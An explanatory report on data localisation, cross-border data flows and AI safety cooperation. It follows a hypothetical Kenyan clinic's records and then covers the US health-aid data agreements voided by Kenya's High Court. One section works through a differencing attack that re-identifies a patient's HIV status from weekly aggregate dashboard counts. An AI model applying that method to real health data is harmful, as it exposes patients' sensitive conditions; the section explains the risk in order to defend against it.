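# Data sovereignty, cross-border data flows and AI safety cooperation between democracies and developing states

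## How AI development moves data across borders, and why states want control of it

A cross-border data flow is the movement of data from one country to another. The term includes remote access. When an engineer in California opens a database in Nairobi, data flows from Kenya to the United States, even though the stored copy stays in Nairobi. AI developers rely on such flows at almost every stage. They collect training data from many countries, run their models in a fairly small number of large data centres, and serve users nearly everywhere.

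By 2024, 172 countries and autonomous regions had restricted or complicated the transfer of personal data abroad, according to a count cited in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026). Many of these rules rest on the idea of data sovereignty, a state's or community's ability to decide who may access, use, keep and pass on data in which it has an interest. Data localisation, a narrower term, is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country.

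Localisation laws vary a good deal in strength. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (a body of mostly rich countries) and the World Trade Organization, gives examples. Swedish law requires firms to keep accounting records in Sweden for seven years but lets them hold copies elsewhere. Australian law requires health records to stay in Australia but lets patients and registered care providers open them from abroad. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store "important data" in China, and the study classes the law among those that forbid transfers or allow them only case by case.

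In AI safety cooperation, governments work together on the dangers of advanced AI by testing models, comparing methods and exchanging reports of failures. Much of this work is done through AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The work also requires data, such as test questions in the languages people speak and details of what went wrong in an incident. A law passed to protect patients or build up a national industry may therefore also determine whether a foreign institute can find out how a model behaves in Swahili.

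The categories "democracies" and "developing states" overlap. Democracy concerns how a country chooses its rulers, while the World Bank defines developing countries by income. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, counts all low-income, lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries as developing, and together they hold more than 80% of the world's people. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya are both democracies and developing countries, so a data dispute between Kenya and the United States is between two democracies of very different wealth.

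### A clinic's notes, followed abroad

In a hypothetical case, a clinic in Nairobi stores its electronic patient notes with an American cloud company whose servers are in a third country. At this stage whole notes cross the border, including names, telephone numbers, diagnoses and the doctor's remarks. The clinic still has a fair amount of control, because its contract forbids the company to read the notes and it can delete them or move them to a competitor. Kenya's data protection law also continues to bind the clinic. But the company holds the servers, and both the United States and the country where the servers are located may have legal power over the notes. Cloud companies also keep several copies in different places, so, according to the OECD/WTO paper, a transfer that looks domestic can involve a cross-border flow.

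Next, a foreign developer proposes to fine-tune a model on the notes, which means training an existing model further on specialised examples. The clinic first removes names and other direct identifiers, but someone who combines the de-identified notes with other sources may still recognise people in them. A copy of several thousand notes goes abroad, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The clinic can demand that the developer delete the copy afterwards, but the weights still hold whatever the model learned. Zable and Verhulst (2026) write in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* that once data enters a training pipeline, outsiders can hardly trace, audit or contest its later use. The clinic now controls only what its contract reserved, such as free use of the model or a share of the income, and has few ways to check that the developer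 complies.

The developer then sells access to the improved model. When a nurse types in a patient's symptoms, the text goes to a server abroad, which sends back an answer. Each query moves new data across the border, and some queries are more revealing than the old notes because they concern someone sitting in the room. The provider's terms set how long it keeps the queries and whether it trains on them. The clinic controls what its staff type, and it could avoid sending data abroad altogether by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, on its own computer. This is often a poor substitute because, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), data centres in most countries lack the specialised chips for advanced models, which leaves a choice between running limited models on ordinary servers and sending data to outside providers.

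Suppose a safety institute in Europe wants to know whether the model copes with Kenyan cases. It asks the clinic for two hundred notes, each with the correct diagnosis as judged by Kenyan doctors. The set is tiny, but its value depends on secrecy, since a model that has seen the test items in training can score well from memory. Anyone who holds the set can spoil it by letting a model train on it, so sending a copy would give the institute that power too. The clinic could keep sole control of the set by having the institute run the test in Nairobi, using existing methods for testing without exporting the data. Even then, the institute alone might decide whether to publish the results.

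Finally, the model recommends a dangerous dose for a child. The developer files an incident report with the institute, quoting the nurse's query and the model's reply. Line for line, this report may be the most useful safety information in the example, but it also sends one patient's details across the border with a date, a drug and a place, which makes the patient easy to recognise. The institute may pass the report to its counterparts elsewhere. By this stage the clinic has almost no say over the data, and the patient depends on the confidentiality rules of offices that neither has ever dealt with.

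A law that requires a clinic to keep its notes on a server in Kenya does not limit their use in fine-tuning, queries, testing or incident reports unless it also restricts copying and remote access. A restriction broad enough to keep a careless developer from using the notes will probably also keep a safety institute from using them.

### The case for open flows

Many people can use the same data at once without using it up, unlike oil or other raw materials. One research group can search a clinic's notes for early signs of cancer while another uses them to plan remote care. By this reasoning, every barrier to sharing data wastes some of its value.

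Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich (2023), in *Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows*, a United Nations University brief, argue that developers need to train AI models on large and varied datasets from around the world to make them accurate and less biased. A medical model trained on data from Boston hospitals, for example, will have few malaria cases to learn from. *AI's Political Impact* gives a reason why developing countries in particular might want to pool data: theirs tends to be scattered across agencies and informal systems, and across dozens or hundreds of language communities, many too small to justify a specialised model. Swahili, for instance, is spoken in several countries, and a rule that keeps each country's recordings at home leaves each with a smaller collection to train on.

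*The Open-Weight Paradox* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's performance in clusters of graphics processors, the chips on which developers train and run large models. China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining tenth, so most countries have to send data abroad to use the strongest models. Open data flows also let researchers work on shared datasets and help exporters of software and services reach foreign customers. They help safety testers too, because safeguards that work in English can fail in a language the developer never tried, and test material in that language has to come from people who speak it.

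### The case for control

The OECD/WTO paper sorts governments' reasons for regulating data into five groups: privacy, access for regulators and auditors, national security, protection against intrusion, and industrial policy. All five apply to the clinic's notes. Patients want confidentiality, and a health inspector wants to see the records without asking a foreign company. Records of officials' or soldiers' illnesses would interest a hostile government. A breach abroad is hard to investigate from Nairobi, and a Kenyan firm might want to build the diagnostic model itself.

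Dependence on a few suppliers adds to these worries. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two-thirds of the world's cloud market, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in late 2024, according to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. A supplier in that position, or its government, can threaten to cut a country off, and may not need to make the threat openly. *AI's Political Impact* argues that a country's dependence on another for trade, finance and security can by itself influence which technology it buys.

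Another complaint is about who profits. Zable and Verhulst convened nineteen practitioners, including officials from Taiwan, Brazil and Germany and staff of Microsoft and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The two heard that people in poorer countries fear "digital colonialism", in which firms take local data and languages, build AI services from them and sell those services back. The clinic, for example, would pay a monthly fee for a model that its own notes had improved. Nineteen invited experts cannot show how common such deals are, and Zable and Verhulst do not claim the group was representative. But the mechanism is plausible enough, and it explains the demand for benefit sharing, a duty to give the supplier of data or samples part of what others make from them, such as products, income or technology.

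Some governments also regard data as a bargaining chip, and they have few others. The United Nations' AI Advisory Body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance, a figure UNCTAD cites. But according to the World Bank chapter, a developing country's data is rarely enough to offset its dependence, because the data is so fragmented.

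A state can also control a dataset without protecting the information in it. Zable and Verhulst describe a navigation app in Taiwan that showed drivers accurate countdowns to the next green light. The government kept the official timings on protected networks, and nobody had released them. The company inferred them from where its users' vehicles stopped and started, so no transfer took place that a data-export law could have covered.

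### What localisation costs, and what it brings

The OECD/WTO study is the best attempt so far to quantify the economic effects of data rules. It surveyed businesses online in May and June 2022 and received 85 complete responses from 32 economies. It also used a gravity model, a standard statistical method for explaining trade between pairs of countries, to estimate how exports respond to an OECD index of restrictions on digital services. Both sets of results were fed into the WTO's Global Trade Model, a simulation of the world economy built on 2017 data. In the simulation, data rules affect the economy through trade costs, the cost of managing data, and trust, which is represented as customers' greater willingness to pay when safeguards exist.

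| If every region did the following | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Abolished its rules on data transfers | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| Allowed transfers with safeguards | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Required case-by-case approval of all transfers | −8.45% | −4.53% |
| Removed existing localisation rules | +0.26% | +0.18% |
| Required local storage, with transfers still allowed | +0.19% | +0.04% |
| Required local storage and banned transfers in finance, telecoms and computing services | −0.95% | −0.56% |
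| Required local storage and banned transfers in all sectors | −8.49% | −4.63% |

Requiring local storage alone has almost no effect on GDP. The study's summary reports a loss of less than 0.1%, while its main text reports a gain of 0.04% because some countries would be relaxing stricter rules. The economic harm comes from banning transfers. Low-income economies would gain most from looser rules. Removing existing localisation rules would raise their GDP by over 1%, and a worldwide move to transfers with safeguards would raise it by about 5%. Abolishing all transfer rules, however, would make the world poorer, because the loss of trust would outweigh the savings in costs.

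The estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest. Every figure for data-management costs comes from those 85 firms, and around 30% of respondents did not know what localisation would cost them. Firms pay for compliance but see little of the public benefit, so surveying them alone gives a one-sided picture. A more serious limitation, noted in the study, is that the trade model leaves out economies of scale and network effects (a service becoming more valuable as more people use it). Both could help a protected home industry grow strong enough to compete. The study therefore estimates the losses that localisation would have to recoup, but it cannot refute a government's case for localising data to build such an industry.

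The simulation does not represent the training of AI models, and it includes no cost for a language missing from the training data or a safety test that nobody could run. Its results are a reasonable guide to the price of hosting data and selling digital services across borders, but a poor guide to changes in model quality.

Sun and Trefler (2023), in *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade*, tracked the use of 35,575 mobile apps from 2015 to 2020 and matched each app to its developer's AI patents. Adding AI raised an app's foreign users more than tenfold on average, but strong restrictions on data flows in the users' country halved the effect. Chen (2025), in *Discussant Comments on The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation*, summarises a later version in which AI only triples digital exports, though restrictions still halve the effect. She also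 asks whether other rules, such as cybersecurity laws, might be affecting the results. Both versions count people who open an app, in years before chatbots were widely used. They provide evidence about selling AI into a restrictive country, but not about what a model loses without that country's data. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025) comes closer to that second question with a study of LinkedIn, the professional networking site. It found that workers were matched to jobs less efficiently where policy changes kept users' data out of AI training, but it did not measure what those users gained in privacy.

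Many governments hope that restricting transfers will bring data centres. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested this by comparing data centre openings before and after such laws across 158 countries, 71 of which adopted transfer rules at least as strict as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. They found no effect in most countries. Openings rose by about a third in economies with many consumer-facing industries, but poorer countries showed no measurable change. Openings of cryptocurrency-mining centres, which privacy law does not cover, did not change anywhere, which makes it less likely that a general push for digital industry explains the increase. The records cover large companies with public accounts better than small ones, so a small hosting company in Nairobi could open without appearing in them. Even so, the finding is discouraging for low-income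 states that expect a transfer law alone to attract computing power.

Privacy rules may also increase trade by making foreign services more trustworthy. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, about 7% of the places among the top 30 free apps in the countries it covers shifted from domestic to foreign apps, according to Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Impact of GDPR on data privacy and global digital trade*. Users may have trusted foreign apps more once European rules bound them, but it is equally possible that local publishers struggled with the paperwork.

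### Four legal tools for transfers

Lawyers have developed several ways to let data cross borders under conditions. One is an adequacy decision, a formal finding that another country protects personal data well enough for firms to send it there without further safeguards. If the authorities in Nairobi had made such a finding about the country where the cloud company's servers are, the clinic could send its notes with no special paperwork. By Kässi and Lehdonvirta's classification, public authorities make these findings in the European Union, Britain, Japan and Nigeria, while exporters in Australia, Mexico and South Africa judge for themselves. Adequacy decisions are cheap for firms to use but slow for governments to make, because governments must examine a whole foreign legal system. They also favour countries whose laws resemble the assessor's own.

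Where no adequacy decision exists, the sender can use standard contractual clauses, which are model contract terms that bind the foreign recipient of personal data to specified protections. The clinic and the cloud company would both sign them. These clauses can be used for almost any destination, and multinational groups can use binding corporate rules for internal transfers. Somebody must still learn the other country's privacy law, draft the contract and keep it up to date, and the OECD lists all of these among the costs of conditional transfers. The contract also doesn't bind foreign police, and a small clinic is unlikely to sue a cloud company over a breach it may never hear about.

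Under certification, an approved body examines a company against a published standard, and the certificate then serves as a ground for transferring data. Marwala and colleagues wrote in 2023 that China required a company to pass a government security assessment or obtain a certificate from a designated body before sending personal data out of the mainland. A certificate could spare the clinic from carrying out an inspection it has no staff for. However, the recipient pays for the audit, which is easier for a large firm than for a small one, and the certificate reflects the company's practices only at the time of the audit.

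Trade-treaty clauses apply to governments rather than companies. A typical clause requires each party to let data cross its border for business purposes and forbids it to insist on local storage, with exceptions for certain public aims. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), a paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, criticises clauses modelled on the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement because they restrict governments' power to regulate data flows or require storage at home. Such clauses can therefore limit a government's use of the other three tools. Sun and Trefler cite 72 international agreements that promote free data flows. However, *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, from the Brussels trade-policy think tank ECIPE, classes about 40% of the AI-related provisions in trade agreements as non-binding. It associates these with about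 12% more trade in AI-intensive sectors, against 13% for binding ones. These figures do not prove that the provisions increase trade, because countries that expect to trade more may write more of them. Still, the small gap between the figures suggests that a government may get much of the commercial benefit without giving up its power to legislate.

### Storage at home and actual control

Suppose Kenya ordered the clinic to bring its notes back, and the clinic moved them to a data centre in Nairobi owned by the same American company. Kenyan inspectors could now reach the machines, but the company's engineers could still log in from abroad, and the laws of its home country might still apply to the notes. *AI's Political Impact* names serious criminal investigations as a situation in which this happens. The chips and software would still be foreign. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign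 AI*, add that control can weaken after a model's launch, since each update, round of user feedback or link to an outside service may create a new dependence.

Balcázar, Ferracane and Weymouth (2026) treat strict localisation and conditional transfer as two ways for a state to establish authority over data. Strict localisation keeps the data or the machines within the country's territory, while conditional transfer lets the data leave if the recipient or the destination country meets the home country's legal requirements. In their theory, strict localisation costs a country more when it competes well in digitally delivered services, because it has more business to lose.

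Singh and Sengupta put the point about capacity into a small formal model. They score a country's data control (*D*) and computing infrastructure (*C*) from 0 to 1 and write its control over AI models as

$$M = \min\{1,\; 1 - e^{-a x} + \theta D C\}$$

Here *x* is spending on models, *a* measures how effectively the country turns money into capability, and *θ* measures how strongly data and computing reinforce each other. A country that locks up all its data has *D* close to 1, but if it has hardly any computing power, *C* is near 0 and so is the product *DC*. The data then adds almost nothing to its control over models. The two authors assumed this relationship and did not estimate it, so the equation expresses their view but is not evidence for it. It is consistent with the lack of data centres in poorer countries.

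Belli (2026), writing from Brazil, makes a fuller version of the argument in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*. He defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and says it rests on eight things: data, models, computing power, connectivity, energy, education and research, cybersecurity, and frameworks for AI safety. He thinks most countries cannot be self-sufficient in all eight, and would rather governments build enough skill to choose their dependencies and influence the terms. The World Bank chapter reaches a similar position on grounds of cost. If every country builds its own stack of chips, data centres and models, each loses the economies of scale that made the technology affordable, and the smallest countries lose most. The chapter recommends several suppliers for each layer, open-weight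 models, sound data governance and joint bargaining with like-minded states.

For the clinic, capacity would mean someone in Nairobi who can read the developer's contract, test the model and understand an incident report. Such people are expensive and take years to train. A localisation law takes a parliament few resources to pass, which may be why so many governments start there. Critics tend to overlook that such a law applies before the first copy of the notes leaves the country, when the clinic and the state still have whatever bargaining power they will get. Once the developer has trained a model on the notes, nobody can remove them from the weights.

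## The United States health-aid agreements and the Kenyan court case

In December 2025 the United States offered Kenya up to $1.6 billion over five years to help treat HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and other diseases, in return for access to data from Kenya's national health systems. The Kenyan government accepted, but within three weeks the country's High Court had stopped the deal. A year later the same court declared it void.

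The offer came under the America First Global Health Strategy, which the Trump administration launched in September 2025 after dismantling USAID, the agency that had long run American health aid. The United States was also withdrawing from the World Health Organization (WHO), and so losing the outbreak information that members receive. Under the strategy, the United States makes a separate agreement with each government, giving money in return for information.

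### The template

*Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the standard memorandum of understanding that State Department negotiators start from. For one year the United States pays in full for medicines, tests and the frontline health workers it already supports, and the partner government then takes over these costs in steps. The government also builds integrated data systems to replace separate reporting for each disease. American support shifts from managing clinics to strengthening ministries, with a larger role for private companies and faith-based providers. Further payments depend on the government's own spending and on performance targets. American officials verify those targets with health data, so a country that withholds the data risks losing the money.

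Uganda, which signed its agreement on 10 December 2025, will receive less aid each year while the agreement runs. By 2030 its funding will be 45% lower than when Trump returned to office, according to an estimate by Vincent Lin of the health charity Partners in Health in an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica.

The data obligations can outlast the aid. Alongside the memorandum, countries negotiate one agreement on data and another on "specimens", meaning pathogen samples and their genetic sequences. In *Trump Administration Global Health Agreements*, the American advocacy group Public Citizen compared nine signed memoranda with the template. It found that the template sets a 25-year term for both side agreements, although the memoranda last five years at most. A country that fails to share can lose some or all of its aid.

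Washington had signed 36 of these deals by the end of October 2026, 25 of them in Africa, according to *Court declares Kenya US health funding deal unconstitutional* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. The State Department has published some of the specimen agreements but has refused to release the memoranda until it finishes negotiating with every partner. It told ProPublica to expect an answer to a records request in September 2027. Outside analysts therefore work from about a quarter of the memoranda and very few data agreements, and the ones they haven't seen could be better or worse.

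### What Kenya and Uganda agreed to

News reports value Kenya's deal at $1.6 billion, $2.45 billion or $2.5 billion, depending on what they count and how they round. The United States committed $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya pledged $850 million more in health spending of its own. Together these make the $2.45 billion reported in ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). Most outlets round the total up to $2.5 billion, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) counts only the American share.

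Reports of how long data access lasts vary more widely. African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026) gives the template's term of up to 25 years. The agreement text quoted in People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* shows that Kenya signed for seven years. People Daily dates the signing to 8 December, the day Health Cabinet Secretary Aden Duale briefed the public. The Kenyan health-rights organisation KELIN dates both the framework and the data agreement to 4 December in its *Joint CSO Advocacy on Kenya USA Health Framework* (2025), and the other accounts of the signing ceremony are consistent with that date.

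| Term | Kenya | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| US funds over five years | Up to $1.6 billion | Up to $1.7 billion |
| Length of data access | Seven years | Seven years |
| Systems covered | A list for the two governments to draw up together | Nine, including the central health repository and the system for individual medical records |
| Means of access | Dashboards, reporting tools and, where appropriate, logins | Direct, real-time access through logins or similar means, for US officials and contractors |
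| Personal data | None "to the maximum extent practical" | Only with consent, in an international health emergency, and if nothing else would be timely and accurate |
| Permitted use | Activities and metrics in the health framework | Delivering and auditing health services |
| Governing law | Kenyan law prevails in a conflict | The laws of both countries |
| US cut for each $1 the government underspends | $1 | $2 |

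On reuse, the Kenyan text is stricter than some of its critics suggest. Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2025), in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, found that it confines the United States to the framework's purposes and expressly prohibits any other use. Munga and Mosero found no binding restriction on secondary use. They were partly discussing the wider framework and pathogen data, and partly asking whether anyone could enforce the limits. On enforcement the two commentaries agree. Kenya has no evident way to check what American officials do with the data, and KELIN could find no defined consequences for a breach. (Maleche and Wafula both work for KELIN, so theirs is not a separate opinion.)

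The rules on onward sharing are looser. American contractors may take part in audits of Kenya's data, and in Uganda they get logins. Munga and Mosero found no clear limit on passing Kenyan data to others, and KELIN asked the government to publish any agreements with third parties, including drug companies. The Trump administration plans to have private companies manage and process much of the data, so this may be the most important gap in practice.

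Kenya's agreement has no rules on AI, which the human rights researcher Shirley Genga criticises in *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (JURIST, 2026). Its rules on storing and disposing of data would not cover what a trained model had already learned from the data. Training a commercial diagnostic model on Kenyan records would probably break the purpose clause, but training a model to predict outbreaks might be allowed because disease surveillance is one of the framework's activities.

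African Business goes further and describes the deals as an attempt to obtain training data for American technology companies. It cites no clause that provides for this and no company that has received such data. The motive is plausible, since national health records could be very valuable to AI developers, but it is unproven that the agreements supply companies with training data.

The purpose clause could also hinder safety work. According to the German development agency GIZ, cited in African Business, only 2% of the world's AI training data comes from Africa, and language models have given African users potentially harmful medical information. The agreement does not provide for using Kenyan records to test for such errors, so a safety institute would probably need new permission.

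### "Aggregated, de-identified data"

Critics say the agreements give the United States too much access to national health systems. Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Biden, told ProPublica that the United States was in effect demanding a login, and would never accept the same demand from another country. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, asked whether American officials could refuse someone a visa because of an illness in the records. State Department spokesperson Tommy Pigott replied that the agreements "share only the same kinds of aggregated, de-identified data" that health programmes have used for years, and that the US government receives no personally identifiable information.

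The comparison with past practice is only partly right. PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, used anonymised data but kept it in its own systems, apart from government health records. Uganda's agreement gives American officials and contractors access to the government's systems. Pigott described the data that officials receive, while Psaki worried about what they could see once logged in. Pigott's assurance about personal information also goes further than the signed texts, which allow it to be shared in limited circumstances.

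KELIN could not establish whether Kenya would combine patients' records into totals before sending the data to the United States or whether American systems would combine them on arrival. If American systems did it, individual patients' records would leave Kenya.

Even a system that releases nothing but totals can expose a patient. Suppose a small clinic's dashboard shows these figures a week apart:

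| Patients at the clinic | 1 March | 8 March | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All registered patients | 212 | 213 | +1 |
| Men aged 50 or over | 24 | 25 | +1 |
| On HIV treatment | 87 | 88 | +1 |
| On tuberculosis treatment | 31 | 31 | 0 |

If one new registration was the only change to the patient records that week, the last column describes the new patient, a man of at least 50 who takes HIV treatment but not tuberculosis treatment. A neighbour who saw the village schoolteacher register that week now knows the teacher's HIV status. Neither report contains a name, and every count is above 20, so a rule that hides very small numbers would not have protected him.

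More generally, let $n_1(A)$ and $n_2(A)$ be the number of patients with characteristic $A$ in the first and second reports. As long as existing patients' details stay the same,

$$n_2(A)-n_1(A)=\text{arrivals with }A-\text{departures with }A$$

When one patient arrives and none leave, the right-hand side is 1 if the new patient has the characteristic and 0 if not. Subtracting the first report from the second therefore reveals that patient's entry for every characteristic the dashboard counts.

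The method requires knowing from another source who arrived, and it works badly when many people come and go, so a monthly total for a whole county would usually be safe. Real-time access makes the attack easier because even a busy clinic registers only one person over a short enough interval. Reporting less often, combining clinics or adding small random errors to the counts would make the attack harder, though each would also make a new outbreak harder to spot. KELIN found that the Kenyan agreement set no threshold for when data counts as identifiable.

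The experts ProPublica consulted described a risk, but none of them pointed to a patient who had been identified in this way through these agreements. Still, the State Department's assurance concerns the form of the data, and the example shows that the form alone does not protect patients.

### Kenya's data laws

Kenyan law already restricted such transfers. The Data Protection Act of 2019 classes health data as sensitive and allows it to leave the country only with adequate safeguards or the patient's consent. Regulations under the Act permit data sharing between governments if both sides accept reciprocal protections. Otherwise, organisations must store or process data from primary and secondary care on servers in Kenya. The Digital Health Act of 2023 makes health data a strategic national asset and requires storage in Kenya. It permits transfers abroad only in prescribed cases, mainly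 when patients travel for treatment.

Munga and Mosero conclude that routine sharing with the United States appears to fall outside those exceptions. Genga views the agreement more favourably, counting the clause that gives priority to Kenyan law as a win for Kenya and considering the basic privacy safeguards arguably adequate. Both views may be right, in which case the agreement gives priority to laws that forbid much of the sharing it was meant to arrange.

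Kenya had already enforced the Data Protection Act against a foreign technology venture. In 2023 it suspended Worldcoin, a project linked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Worldcoin had used a device called the Orb to collect biometric data from about 300,000 Kenyans to build a digital identity system. In 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that the project had broken the Act, barred the company from collecting or processing biometric data in Kenya, and ordered it to delete the data it had.

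A deletion order carries some weight with a company that hopes to operate in Kenya, but it would carry much less with the US government. The Consumers Federation of Kenya similarly argued in its case against the health deal that once the data had gone abroad, no Kenyan court or regulator could recall it or supervise its use, according to the Kenyan newspaper Nation. The federation therefore sued before any data was transferred.

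### From suspension to judgment

Opposition began before the signing. On 2 December 2025 the Kenyan whistleblower Nelson Amenya posted on X about a sample specimen agreement, warning that it would expose the country's health records. The government published the signed texts only after sustained public pressure. By then the consumer federation and Senator Okiya Omtatah had filed petitions arguing that ministers had bypassed the public and Parliament and that the data terms violated the right to privacy.

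Two High Court judges suspended the deal in December, but their orders differed in scope. On 11 December Justice Bahati Mwamuye blocked the framework only "insofar as it provides for or facilitates" the transfer of health data, as quoted in The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. On 19 December Justice Mwita stopped the whole framework while Omtatah's case proceeded, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch*. The second order put the health programmes at risk as well as the data transfers.

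The Attorney General took the matter to the Court of Appeal in January 2026. Meanwhile, Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court refused a request to withdraw one of the petitions. According to Radio Generation's *High Court blocks withdrawal of Kenya–US health data case*, she held that a private settlement could not end a public-interest case while constitutional questions remained open. She set the combined petitions for hearing on 25 May.

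On 12 May the Court of Appeal lifted the order of 19 December, giving the temporary permission that ProPublica mentions. It gave its reasons in October, in a ruling that the Nairobi outlet Capital FM covered in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Some later reports wrongly say the judges lifted the block in October. The ruling dealt with the December order against the whole framework. It is unclear whether Mwamuye's narrower ban on data transfers was still in force, or whether any Kenyan data reached the United States under the agreement before the High Court struck it down.

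The three appeal judges based their decision on the danger to patients. The government said that the affected programmes served about 1.4 million Kenyans, and that interrupting HIV and tuberculosis treatment could lead to drug resistance. Opponents replied that the government had increased its own funding to cover possible gaps. The judges found that some patients could die, a harm that no later ruling could undo. They also worried that the money might go elsewhere before the appeal was over. The petitioners had likewise argued that harm involving data would be irreversible, so the court had to choose which harm to prevent. It protected treatment and left the constitutional question open.

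On 8 December 2026, Justice Nyaundi declared both the Cooperation Framework and the Data Sharing Agreement void with immediate effect. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) reported that her main ground was that the process leading to them had breached Article 10 of the constitution, which requires public participation, transparency and accountability. She also found that the deal did not meet the requirement in Kenyan law for a data protection assessment. New Vision's *Health* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, quotes her as calling this a breach of "a mandatory statutory provision".

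Nyaundi accepted the government's argument that the agreement was not a treaty and did not need ratification by Parliament, but she held that ministers still could not commit Kenyans to it without meaningful public participation. She rejected the argument that the case was premature, because the constitution also protects people against a credible threat of a violation. She also rejected the government's defence that it would mainly share anonymised totals, observing that the agreement allowed personal information to be shared in some circumstances. She held that the government could not share a national strategic asset with another country without safeguards and public oversight. According to these accounts, she relied on the wording of the agreement and did not have to decide how easily someone could re-identify a patient from totals.

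The Attorney General and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner asked the judge to suspend the judgment for 30 days, and she refused. The data regulator's involvement is striking because Maleche and colleagues had wanted that office to lead scrutiny of such agreements.

The government could correct the faulty process by consulting the public, carrying out the assessment and signing again. It is less clear whether it could sign the same text, because Nyaundi also found the data-sharing agreement itself unconstitutional, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A new agreement might therefore also need clearer limits on personal information.

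Duale announced an appeal the same day and promised to obey the judgment in the meantime, according to another Capital FM story, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The case will return to the Court of Appeal. In October, its judges gave priority to patients' treatment, but they also stressed that no court had declared the framework unconstitutional. The government can no longer rely on that point.

Other governments may face similar challenges. In March 2026 the lawyer Bernard Okpi sued Nigeria's government over its agreement, partly on privacy grounds. The case was still pending when ProPublica reported on it. Liberia has no national data privacy law, so its citizens would have fewer statutes to rely on in court. Its memorandum nevertheless calls for linked systems covering health, laboratories, agriculture and the environment.

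### Countries that refused, and countries that bargained

Zambia, Zimbabwe and Ghana rejected the first offers they received. Nick Mangwana, a senior official in Zimbabwe's information ministry, said the country would have supplied biological material and data for years without a guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines or treatments, and that the United States had not offered its own epidemiological data in return. Zambian negotiators objected to providing up to 25 years of data for five years of aid, and also faced demands for access to critical minerals. Ghana resisted sharing health data and pathogen samples.

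A country that declines to share data can lose American aid, and ProPublica reported that this loss was already proving devastating in the three countries. Alberto Lemma, a researcher at the ODI Global think tank, argued in African Business that a country loses nothing by declining because it stays where it was, but this is true only of the data. The United States also loses when countries refuse. When Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2026, five of that country's nine neighbours had no health agreement with Washington, so American officials lacked a bilateral route to their outbreak data.

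Countries that did sign often improved on the template. In the texts Public Citizen could compare, every country had shortened the term for specimens and most had shortened the term for data, usually to seven or ten years. Two memoranda made termination a last resort if a country failed to share, and Lesotho removed the penalty for breaching the specimen agreement. Senegal obtained a public statement that its deal gives the United States no access to private patient data and leaves data protection under Senegalese law, but the statement was in a press release, which is weaker than a clause in the agreement.

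ProPublica links the later improvements to the outcry in Kenya, which may be true of some protections, but Kenya had already cut the data term to seven years. A health ministry official also said that Kenya had declined a specimen-sharing agreement and would instead test outbreak samples jointly with the Americans. An earlier draft reported in Nation had included physical specimens and genetic sequences. By these measures, the agreement that the High Court struck down was one of the more protective ones. Its negotiators had won concessions that the public could not see until after the signing.

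### Who benefits from the data and samples

The dispute over pathogen samples is older than these agreements. In December 2006 Indonesia, then the country worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending influenza samples to a WHO network because nothing guaranteed it fair access to the vaccines that companies made from them. WHO members responded in 2011 with rules that link the sharing of pandemic influenza viruses to access to vaccines and other products. They are still negotiating similar rules for other pathogens in an annex to the 2025 Pandemic Agreement, which cannot enter into force without it.

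The American template offers less. Its benefit-sharing clause covers products based "primarily" on a country's samples. The United States commits to prioritising that country's requests for these products after American needs, at the price the United States pays. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) points out that developers often combine material from several sources, so the United States could argue that no single country's samples were the primary basis of a vaccine. The template also allows the United States to pass samples to up to ten partners outside government, which have no duty to share what they make.

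Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique won the right to know when the United States passes on their samples, but their agreements dropped the limit of ten recipients. Nigeria also secured a promise of help with product donations and priority access to products. In exchange, it must begin sending requested material within five days unless both sides agree otherwise, the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times reported in *Kenyan Court Voids $2.45 Billion U.S. Health Deal* (allAfrica, 2026).

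In July 2026 African states proposed a common arrangement at the WHO under which manufacturers would set aside 20% of their relevant products as they made them during a health emergency, half as donations and half at cost. The WHO would distribute these according to need, regardless of which country had supplied the pathogen. Each sample and sequence would carry a permanent identifier so that suppliers could trace its use. The arrangement would be more useful to a small country than a bilateral promise tied to its own samples. However, negotiators had not agreed on the text, and the United States was not taking part.

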